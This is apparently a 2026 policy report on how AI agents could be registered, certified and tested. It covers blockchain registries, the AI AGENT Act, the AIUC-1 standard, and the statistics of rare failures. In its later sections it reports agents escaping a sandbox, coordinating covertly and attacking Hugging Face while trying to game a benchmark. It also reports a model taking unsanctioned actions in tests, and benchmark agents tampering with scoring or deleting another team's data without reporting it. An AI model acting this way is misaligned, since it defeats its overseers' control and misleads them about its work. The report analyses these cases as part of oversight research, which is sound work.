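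The standard recommends validation when more is at stake. But relabeling the photographs would show only whether the labels were right, not whether the agent had leaked the photographs. A developer in another part of the *ERC-8004* thread describes performance bonds, which sellers forfeit to the client if they fail at a job. A bond could compensate a client who discovers and proves the leak, but not one who never notices it.

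Ratings also become outdated when the owner changes the agent's model, because the agent keeps the same registry number. Copying and merging agents create similar problems. The best solution relies on trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains how these can certify that a particular program produced a particular output. If every rating recorded the program's version, a buyer could ignore ratings of older versions, but ERC-8004 doesn't require ratings to record it.

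The reply is weaker for an agent that sends its requests to a model on another company's servers. Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can confirm where data came from but not that the data is correct. The computer could show that an answer came from that company, but the buyer wouldn't know if the company had quietly updated its model.

### Two designs with more checks before listing

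Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, consider ERC-8004 too limited to support commerce between agents. They propose giving a lasting identity to tools, skills and services as well as agents, and verifying the claimed abilities and security of each. A blockchain would store compact proofs of the results of these checks, while central servers would hold details that change often, such as prices and reputation.

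The labeling agent, for example, could have a record of passing a labeling test before its first customer arrived. That would help newcomers and give buyers better evidence than the agent's own description. But a capability test only measures what an agent can do, and an agent that labels accurately might still leak the photographs. TessIndex would also let creators issue and trade assets linked to their agents, which would make a falsely good record more valuable.

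*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design modeled on the internet's domain name system. A central "root" approves registries, the registries check and list agents, and "resolvers" help buyers search the listings. Unlike ERC-8004, this design has an authority, the root, that can revoke a registry that turns malicious and alert the resolvers.

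A buyer can then choose among three levels of authentication:

| Level | What the buyer checks |
|---|---|
| Basic | The agent holds valid certificates and the connection is secure |
| Enhanced | A tamper-evident log also shows the agent's registration and certificate |
| Advanced | Signed domain records also match the certificate's key |

In tests, the prototype handled more than 29,000 searches a second, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. But each level only makes it harder to impersonate an agent, and a valid identity doesn't guarantee benign behavior. A labeling service that sells its customers' photographs could own its domain, hold valid certificates and appear in the log, and so pass all three levels.

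## The AI AGENT Act and other plans to register agents by law

A bill before the US Senate would give people a legal right to send an AI agent to a large website, roughly the issue Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over in court. In exchange, the company behind the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The agent would also owe duties to its user, much like those a lawyer owes a client.

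Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. His office published a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and asked for comments (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Congressional Record lists no other sponsor. It is still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

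Warner seems to have changed little between the June draft (Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and the bill introduced in July (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Both are 25 pages long and cite the same statutes, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the introduced bill, S. 5051, as having the same main parts. The draft is therefore a good guide to the bill's wording, though individual clauses may differ and the committee could rewrite any of them.

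### Which agents and platforms the bill covers

The draft applies to "custodial user agents". These are software agents that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can all qualify, so a popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents.

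This definition requires an agent to act transparently, so a company whose agent hides what it is could argue that the agent isn't a custodial user agent and that the company owes none of the duties. The agent would then have no right of access, but some agents don't need one. Perplexity's Assistant works through the shopper's own browser, and the Ninth Circuit treated its visits to Amazon as the shopper's. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has agents enter through a separate "door" and does not address agents that control a user's browser. A company whose agent already gets in through the user's browser has less reason to register.

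Individuals may have to register too, because the draft counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. For example, a hobbyist whose home-made agent manages their shopping account would need to register before the agent could use the new interface.

Warner cited the July attack on Hugging Face when he presented the bill. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had escaped a test environment and were responsible for the attack. The evaluator METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 carried out the attack. The AI AGENT Act would not have covered them, because no user had authorized them to act on a platform.

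Other bills come closer to that case. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the House in September. The bill calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Warner's own Secure AI Development Act would require the most advanced models to be tested before release, with the National Security Agency leading the testing. It would also create a public registry of those models, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The AI AGENT Act's draft doesn't link its registry to such test results, even though many agents would run on the tested models.

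### What an agent would owe its user

If someone tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", an example from Davis Wright Tremaine, it may choose one that costs far more than they expected. The draft would require the agent to:

- protect the user's data and use it only for the delegated service, never for advertising or profiling
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
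- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission

Users could not waive these duties. Most of them concern how the agent behaves toward its user, which Cloudflare's and Visa's published requirements barely address. An agent might breach the second or third duty by choosing the expensive hotel, or by choosing the $39 kettle when another listing offered one for $25.

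Because software can't pay a fine, the draft requires an agent's provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure the agent complies. It attributes the agent's violations to the provider if they form a pattern or practice, so a single bad booking would probably not be enough.

For a pattern of violations, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation, so a flaw that affected 10,000 users could in theory cost the provider over $500 million, though a court could impose much less.

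The person with the hotel bill might still get nothing back. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but doesn't give them a right to sue, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds that it does not assign the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The bill leaves that problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

### Registration first, evaluation later

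The draft would register providers rather than individual agents, although Senator Mark Warner's office describes the planned list as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". One registration would cover every agent a provider offers, and the draft doesn't require a new one when the provider changes an agent's model, instructions or tools.

The FTC could let providers register through self-attestation. The FTC or a recognized certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Access depends on registering, not on passing the evaluation, so a provider could apparently operate for six months on self-attestation alone. The draft also leaves the FTC to decide what the evaluation covers and what happens to a provider that fails.

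Self-attestation reportedly failed in the example that Senator Mark Warner's office uses to justify registration. The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says that registration would guard against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", which collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook asked the people involved to certify that they had deleted the data. They did, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed.

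### The legal effect of a certificate

A registered provider could also seek certification from an independent body that the FTC recognizes. Under the draft, certification in good standing creates a "rebuttable presumption of compliance" with the duties to users, which means a court or agency would assume the provider is meeting those duties until someone produces evidence that it isn't.

If the FTC accused a certified provider of steering users toward hotels that pay it a commission, the judge would start by assuming that the provider had complied. The FTC could rebut this with evidence, such as booking records showing that the agent repeatedly passed over cheaper, equally good hotels.

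That is a limited advantage in court, because the FTC would normally have to prove its case against an uncertified provider too. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption usually requires the other side to produce some evidence, but it doesn't change who has to persuade the judge. The FTC would rarely sue without any evidence, so it would often meet this requirement with material it already had.

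Certification could matter more in the FTC's own proceedings, including those to remove a provider from the registry. The draft requires the agency to consider certification there but doesn't assign the burden of proof. Certification could also matter more when the FTC seeks civil penalties for a rule violation. The agency generally has to show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful, and a provider could cite its certificate as a reason it believed its conduct was lawful.

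Certified agents would owe the same duties and face the same fines as uncertified ones, and the draft doesn't promise them fewer inspections. In practice, though, FTC lawyers with too many cases might go after uncertified providers first, which would amount to lighter checks for certified ones. The presumption doesn't apply to a platform's own security standards, so Amazon could still turn a certified agent away for failing those.

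### Does the certifier test the agent?

A certification body would have to publish standards of "conduct, governance, and technical practices" for agents that are at least as strict as the duties to users. It would also have to assess periodically whether those it certifies meet those standards.

"Conduct" could mean the agent's behavior. A certifier might give an agent 1,000 hotel requests, some with malicious instructions hidden in the listings, and count how often it overspent or leaked data. Another certifier could instead read the provider's privacy policy, check its access controls and interview its engineers. The draft permits either approach. It sets no pass rate and doesn't tie the certificate to a model version. CyberScoop describes the certifiers' job as vetting the companies that sell agents. That is cheaper than testing the agents, and it is probably what most certifiers would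 do unless the FTC asked for more.

The records that agents must keep would be good evidence for a certifier because they show what the agent did on real jobs. The draft gives users access to their own records but doesn't mention certifiers, so a certifier would have to get the records from the provider, either with the users' consent or with personal details removed.

The draft does more about conflicts of interest. The FTC may not recognize a certifier that a single provider or large platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a certifier with four clients that each supplied a quarter of its income would still qualify, even though all its income would come from companies it was supposed to judge. TRUSTe had many clients for its privacy seals and was independent of each of them, but it still wasn't strict.

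### How an agent or provider loses access

Users, platforms and the FTC could each remove an agent, and the draft treats these cases differently:

| Who acts | Against | On what ground | Protection for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An agent | Withdrawn consent | None needed |
| Platform | An agent | Unregistered provider, or repeated fraudulent or malicious activity | None specified |
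| Platform | An agent | Breach of the platform's privacy or security standards | Written reasons, time to fix the problem, appeal to the FTC |
| FTC | A provider | Breach of duties by the provider or one of its agents | Left to the FTC's rules |

The June draft gave providers 14 days to fix a security problem but marked the number as provisional. The platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The platform would have to file its standards with the FTC, which would publish them, and report the reasons for each denial. On appeal, the FTC could restore access if the denial was arbitrary or the information the platform submitted didn't support it.

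That is more protection than the private programs offer, since neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare mentions an appeal to anyone outside the company. It would also constrain Amazon, which could keep blocking agents from unregistered providers but would need a published standard and a stated reason to block agents from registered ones. Amazon could still charge reasonable fees when an agent used its site unusually heavily, for instance by checking a price thousands of times an hour.

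Removal by the FTC is less targeted. Because the provider holds the registration, losing it would shut out all the provider's agents, including any that had done nothing wrong. The draft is unclear about whether a single violation is enough for removal. One clause covers any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean once. Another attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern, and Senator Mark Warner's office refers to "repeat violations". The draft also doesn't stop the owners of a deregistered company from registering a new one.

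### Registration backed by money

The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed three levels of registration for agents. At the first, an agent has an identifier. At the second, it has a legally defined record that comes with certain protections. The third adds a surety bond and a way to resolve disputes. The AI AGENT Act covers much of the first two levels, although it registers providers rather than agents. It has nothing like the third, which could help the user with the hotel bill.

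A surety bond is a guarantee from a financial company, the surety, that valid claims against someone will be paid up to a fixed amount. Many US states require building contractors and car dealers to have one. If a dealer cheats a customer and won't pay, the surety pays the customer and then recovers the money from the dealer. The surety therefore sets its price by how likely claims are and whether the dealer could repay it. An insurer normally bears the loss itself, so its price depends on how often claims arise and how much they cost.

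Take two booking agents that each make 100,000 bookings a year, where a valid claim averages $300. The first agent causes a claim in one booking out of 1,000, and the second in one out of 100. The expected cost per booking, before the insurer's expenses and profit, is

$$0.001 \times \$300 = \$0.30 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.01 \times \$300 = \$3.00.$$

The insurer counts claims and charges ten times as much for the second agent, which gives the provider a reason to fix the agent or withdraw it. The insurer doesn't have to decide whether the agent is careless, deceptive or confused by hotel websites, or whether an agent can have a character. A website that knew the premium would also learn something about the agent's record.

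The size of the bond also matters, because the second agent would generate about 83 claims a month and use up a $50,000 bond in roughly two months. The bond would work only if disputes were cheap to resolve, since few people would go to court over $300. Someone would have to decide whether the booking resulted from the agent's error or the user's vague instruction, and the records required by the AI AGENT Act would help.

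This kind of pricing works best for frequent, visible losses. A new agent has no claims history, so an insurer would have to rely on tests or the provider's credentials. Some insurers already tie coverage to a certificate, AIUC-1. Claims could also arrive together, since thousands of agents may run on one model and share its flaws. As with the performance bonds suggested for ERC-8004, an unnoticed leak leads to no claim, so it doesn't affect the price.

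Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who helped design the pseudonymous identifiers discussed at the August workshop, compares registering agents to registering companies. A company has to register before it can do business, so that anyone it harms can find it and sue. Hadfield argues that agents that make deals and move money should face a similar requirement, so that the people they deal with have someone to hold to account. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have also proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the license of any regulator that fell short. The AI AGENT Act's certifiers are a weaker version of this, because providers don't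 have to use them and the draft sets no measurable results. One risk of regulatory markets is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. A government can prevent that only if it can measure how agents behave, which is also the main difficulty in certifying them.

### Whether the technology and the FTC are ready

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports much of what Warner wants to do. She compares the right to bring one's own agent to a 1968 decision that made American telephone companies let customers attach their own devices. But Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that the draft assumes technology that doesn't exist yet: reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to cut an agent off, and security better than today's best. She reads Warner's decision to publish a discussion draft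 as an admission of this. He introduced the bill eight days after her article appeared.

The draft requires records of an agent's actions, not its reasons, so some of the criticism goes beyond what the text says. Software can already log which pages an agent opened and what it bought. Services can cancel an agent's credentials when a user withdraws consent, although that doesn't undo purchases the agent has already made.

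Her objection is much stronger on loyalty. An agent has to infer what its user wants, and Goodman warns that an honest mistake may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. Warner's office says that providers could earn affiliate commissions as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the user's. If the agent then books a $400 hotel that pays a commission, the provider can say that the agent thought the user would value the location. A log of the booking wouldn't show whether that was true. Comparing thousands of bookings with and without commissions might, but the draft doesn't require anyone to do that.

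The FTC would have to write regulations within a year, evaluate registrations within 180 days, recognize certifiers, hear appeals, review platforms' fees and regularly assess compliance. The draft provides no money for any of this. If people who run their own agents also have to register, the number of registrations could be very large, and the FTC would be tempted to accept self-attestations without much scrutiny.

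Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire members of independent commissions. An administration could therefore pressure commissioners to approve a friendly company's agents quickly, or to side with a favored platform that denies access to a rival.

Supporters have answers to the first two doubts. The draft directs NIST to identify suitable open protocols, or to develop standards where none exist. Goodman accepts that a law can push technology forward this way if the institutions behind it are capable enough. Senator Mark Warner argues more broadly, in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), that without action now Congress could "spend the next decade scrambling to catch up". On capacity, his office expects independent certifiers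 to speed up vetting, and says the registry will be able to quickly approve new services and curtail abusive ones.

Certifiers could take over much of the routine work, but the risk of political pressure would remain. The FTC would choose which certifiers to recognize, and its commissioners would still decide which providers to remove.

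## AIUC-1: a certificate for agents that rests partly on testing

The AI AGENT Act would let certifiers choose between reading a provider's paperwork and testing its agents. AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025, requires both. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents.

### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the standard's requirements. There are 51, in six groups:

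| Group | Requirements | Example | Requirements for outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unsafe use of tools | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures | 0 |
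| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks | 0 |

Six of AIUC-1's requirements call for an outside party to test the agent at least every three months. Most of the others concern safeguards, policies and records, and a few are optional. Companies must also run their own tests before deployment. For the society group of requirements, the main evidence is the model developer's test results, which don't cover the agent built on the model.

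Suppose a customer service agent is allowed to refund up to $100. An auditor would check that the agent can use only approved tools, that the software caps each refund, and that a log records every tool call. A tester would then check whether the limits hold by trying to talk the agent into refunding $500 or opening another customer's account.

The agent might also grant $60 refunds to people who don't deserve them. The company's own list of risks determines part of what gets tested, so a tester is most likely to look for this if the company listed it. Companies must record the results and track repairs, but the requirements set no maximum failure rate.

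### Audits, retests and changes

Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls. AIUC runs the recurring tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The audit firm Sensiba says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, so the audit can cover more than policies. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder must keep passing the quarterly tests, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

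Mindgard, which sells testing tools, found no published procedure for what happens after an agent fails a quarterly test. AIUC's July filing cites a web page about maintaining certification, so AIUC may have published one since.

Under the requirements, a company is mostly responsible for checking changes to its own agent. It has to decide which changes need formal approval, such as a new model, a major change to the instructions, or any change that moves test scores by 10 percent. It names the person who approves them and runs its own tests first. If the refund agent got a new model a week after a quarterly test, almost three months could pass before an outsider tested it again.

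AIUC recommends more than this to banks. In its filing, it proposes that they reassess an agent after any material change to its model, instructions, tools, memory or permissions. A bank could usually retest only the affected parts if it could show that the change didn't affect the rest. That seems sensible for agents that change every week.

### ElevenLabs' voice agents

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has one of the best-documented certificates. Companies use its platform to build agents that answer customers' calls, make sales and schedule appointments. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modeled on real failures such as invented answers and prompt injection. It says the tests confirmed that the agents are robust.

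There appears to be no public record of how many tests the agents failed, what ElevenLabs fixed, or what score it needed. The agents faced an average of about 417 tests per category, but a reader can't tell whether they failed none or failed 300 and passed after fixes. The details of successful attacks could help attackers, so there is good reason to keep them secret, and the standard calls for restricted access to test records. Publishing only the number of failures in each category would help attackers much less.

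It is also hard to know which agents the result covers. ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents, each with its own instructions and tools. AIUC warns in its filing that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured. A clinic's booking agent could therefore run on a certified platform and still read out another patient's appointment if the clinic connected it to the wrong database.

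UiPath (2026), an automation company, reports that outside evaluators tested three of its products in more than 2,000 scenarios. That count doesn't make its test easier than ElevenLabs', because, as Mindgard explains, many scenarios are versions of the same attack, and scenarios matter only if they suit the agent's tools and permissions.

Public registries add little information. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows that Alpharun, which sells AI tools for coaching sales staff, has an AIUC-1 entry. The listing doesn't include the model or tools covered, any test results, or whether the certificate is still valid. Buyers may be able to get more from the vendor. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises them to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

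### What a certificate buys

ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company to have active insurance backed by AIUC-1. The policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* uses the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. AIUC-1's tests help insurers price coverage for an agent with no claims history.

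The certificate can also help a vendor sell to large companies, whose security teams want evidence before buying agents. Zeltser considers demand from buyers the clearest reason to get one. If Congress passed the AI AGENT Act and the FTC recognized AIUC, certification could also bring a legal presumption of compliance. But the published entry requirements for Cloudflare's and Visa's agent programs don't include AIUC-1, so for now it mostly helps a vendor get customers and insurance, and does little to get an agent access to websites.

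### Does selling insurance make AIUC strict?

The vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, which can discourage them from looking too closely. AIUC can't easily check them neutrally, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps applicants fix gaps before testing them, as Cloud Security Alliance describes. ElevenLabs and UiPath gave technical advice on the standard before being certified against it, although companies often help write the standards for their industry.

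Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC.

How much AIUC would lose from claims depends on its contract with its partner insurer. Mindgard reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer itself. It designs and prices the policies and earns a commission, while the partner pays the claims. The commission may include a bonus when claims are low.

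Suppose AIUC earned $15,000 for each policy, plus a yearly bonus of $250,000 if total claims stayed low. A weak agent applies, and one large claim against it would wipe out the bonus. Looking only at this year's income, AIUC would gain by insuring it if the chance of that claim were below

$$\frac{\$15{,}000}{\$250{,}000} = 6\%.$$

Without a bonus, AIUC would earn its $15,000 whether or not the claim was made. It would still have some reason to be careful, because an insurer that kept losing money could end the partnership. The actual terms don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the real arrangement.

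The founders' argument has two other gaps. Certified companies don't have to buy insurance, and AIUC pays no claims for those that don't. An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by raising the premium or excluding some losses, which protects the insurer without making the agent safer for the people it interacts with.

The incentive is therefore real but probably too weak to replace independent testing. It would help if someone other than the vendor chose a separate testing firm, and if failure rates were published so that buyers could compare them with their own experience of certified agents. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

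### Stricter tests for more independent agents

AIUC-1 adjusts its requirements to an agent's capabilities, but it has no separate certificate levels for different degrees of independence. Two research designs from 2026 do account for independence.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* begins by defining an "operational envelope", which sets out what an agent may do, in which fields, under which rules, and with how much autonomy. There are four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only makes suggestions and a person approves every action. At the highest, it acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards. If $S$ is the set of test scenarios and $\theta$ the pass mark, then for any two levels with $i > j$,

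$$|S_i| > |S_j| \quad \text{and} \quad \theta_i > \theta_j.$$

A more independent agent thus faces more tests and needs a higher score. The number of tests has to rise with the required score because a stricter claim takes more evidence. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, ten times as many as for a rate below 1 percent. Whoever adopts the design sets the numbers.

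Software generates the tests from a structured description of an industry's regulations. For each rule, it creates at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where the agent should catch a violation. If banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, the software also tests amounts just above and below that threshold. The agent then gets a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

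For example, a simulation at a Vietnamese bank exposed a faulty rule in an agent that was still being trialled. The agent, which checked new customers for money laundering, handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because the rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

The pilot study used 1,800 scenarios from banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology. The method covered 48.3 percent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for tests built around imagined types of user. Its lead over simply asking a model to write tests wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because the method left about half the requirements uncovered, an agent could do well on its tests and still break an untested rule.

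### Checking a bank's claims against its logs

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a bank claims about its own agent. Kevin Werbach, who proposed the three levels of agent registration, is a co-author. A profile states how independently the agent works and where, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. Each profile covers one deployment, including the model version, tools, permissions and responsible owner, so the same product would need a new profile if the bank gave it permission to move money.

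A profile can have one of three levels. It is "asserted" when the bank compiles it from its own records, "validated" when tests in the bank's own environment support it, and "verified" when a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. These levels keep a self-attestation from being mistaken for stronger evidence, while still letting a bank list its low-risk agents cheaply.

Suppose a loan agent, according to its profile, pauses for a person's approval before changing any record, but the logs show that one employee approved 400 changes in an hour, or one every nine seconds. Hsu and colleagues would treat such reflexive approval as evidence against the claim, because in practice the agent is working almost alone. An auditor who only confirmed that the software had an approval button would miss this.

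A profile also sets minimum standards, and an agent that fails a safety minimum cannot get the profile, however well it does on average. The profile has an expiry date and lists the changes that void it or require a partial retest.

Hsu and colleagues also propose giving platforms like ElevenLabs', where customers build agents faster than anyone could assess them, their own profiles. A platform's profile would state what none of its agents can do. For example, its software might prevent any agent from reaching another customer's data. Each agent's profile would build on that guarantee and become void if the guarantee failed. The platform's profile would cover only containment, so the clinic would still have to find out whether its agent books the right appointments.

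This design ties a certificate to a running agent more closely than AIUC-1's requirements do. But it is a working draft, and a bank would have to let the assessor see its logs and permissions. A bank can arrange that with its auditor more easily than a shop can with a stranger's agent.

### From provisional to revoked

A certificate also needs rules for everything that happens after the first test. Suppose an agent's certification can be in one of six states: uncertified, provisional, full, under review, suspended or revoked. A complete scheme would have to settle each move between these states, and AIUC-1's requirements settle only some of them:

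| Move | What a scheme must specify | AIUC-1's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified to provisional | What the agent may do while evidence is still thin | No provisional stage |
| Provisional to full | Tests, pass mark, length of record | Tests, but no pass mark |
| Full to under review | Which changes and incidents count, and who must report them | Company decides which changes need approval |
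| Under review to suspended | Who decides, and how fast | Not specified |
| Suspended to full | What proves that the repair worked | Company tracks repairs, with no rule for restoring a certificate |
| Suspended to revoked | Grounds, appeal, and when the company may reapply | Not specified |

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a design for companies that manage their own agents on Amazon's cloud, shows how specific such rules can be. An agent needs scores of at least 0.90 for correctness and for its use of tools, and a harm rate below 5 percent. Before deployment, it must keep meeting these standards over several rounds of evaluation and get a person's approval. A falling score triggers an automatic demotion, and a data breach sends the agent straight back to draft status. A demoted agent can recover by passing every test again.

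These numbers would need to be stricter for agents that deal with the public, since a harm rate just under 5 percent means harm in almost one case in 20. But fixed triggers make it harder to overlook a bad record, which US customs did with the air carrier in its trusted program.

People who rely on the certificate also need to know when it is suspended. If a shop checked the refund agent's certificate in March and AIUC suspended it in April, the shop would need a current status list to find out. The agent might also be partway through 40 refunds. For the most independent agents, Hsu and colleagues require a tested "safe state" that the system enters when it can't continue. A certifier could require the same on suspension, so that the agent stops taking new requests and hands the 40 unfinished refunds to a person.

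## What tests reveal about how an agent will behave later

Rules for suspending a refund agent's certificate help only if the tests behind the certificate predict how the agent behaves in use. Tests can show large differences between agents, but a low failure rate in a test may not hold for rare events, new versions of the agent, unfamiliar settings, or times when the agent doesn't suspect it is being tested.

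### Agents cheat at very different rates

A good public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring software, reaches its goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

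| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single cheat in a scenario that ran five times would produce a score of 0.8 percent. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

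The ranking also applies to only one kind of behavior. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection. Other tests can also rank the models differently. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's table, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 in an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

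A shop may have reason to care whether an agent tidies a shared store properly, even if the task itself doesn't matter to the shop. Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the same model may do worse where more is at stake. Faisal cites some support from Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. But nobody has shown how to convert a cheating score into, say, a rate of leaked card numbers.

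Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it may be ranking its own customers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that checks on an agent's owner can't replace such measurements. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity benchmark in an offline sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Faisal reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their unapproved message board while looking for ways to cheat the benchmark's scoring software.

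OpenAI would pass almost any check of identity or accountability. It is a registered company with the money to pay for damage, and it confirmed its part on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An agent identifier might have shortened that delay, but it would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had asked the agents only to complete an evaluation.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that safeguards on other models then hindered the victim, Hugging Face, when it tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, so it used a downloadable Chinese model instead. Trusted access is meant to prevent this problem for defenders.

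A similar incident occurred the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

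### Rare failures take thousands of clean runs to rule out

Nine failures in 43 runs are hard to miss. A certifier has a harder job with an agent that fails once in a thousand.

Suppose the certifier wants to state that an agent sends fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds to the wrong customer. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the test runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The certifier can make the statement with 95 percent confidence once an agent that failed 1 time in 1,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

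$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

So the agent needs 2,995 runs without a failure for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The number of runs is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 runs and one in a million requires three million. A single failure raises the requirement for 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 runs to about 4,700.

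Few published tests are this large. If ElevenLabs' voice agents had passed all of the roughly 417 tests in each category, the results would support a failure rate below about 0.7 percent for each.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A certifier could reach 3,000 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 120 times each. But if the agent does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, the certifier has only 25 independent results. If all 25 are clean, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 11 percent. Real agents vary somewhat between runs, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to somewhere between 25 and 3,000 independent ones.

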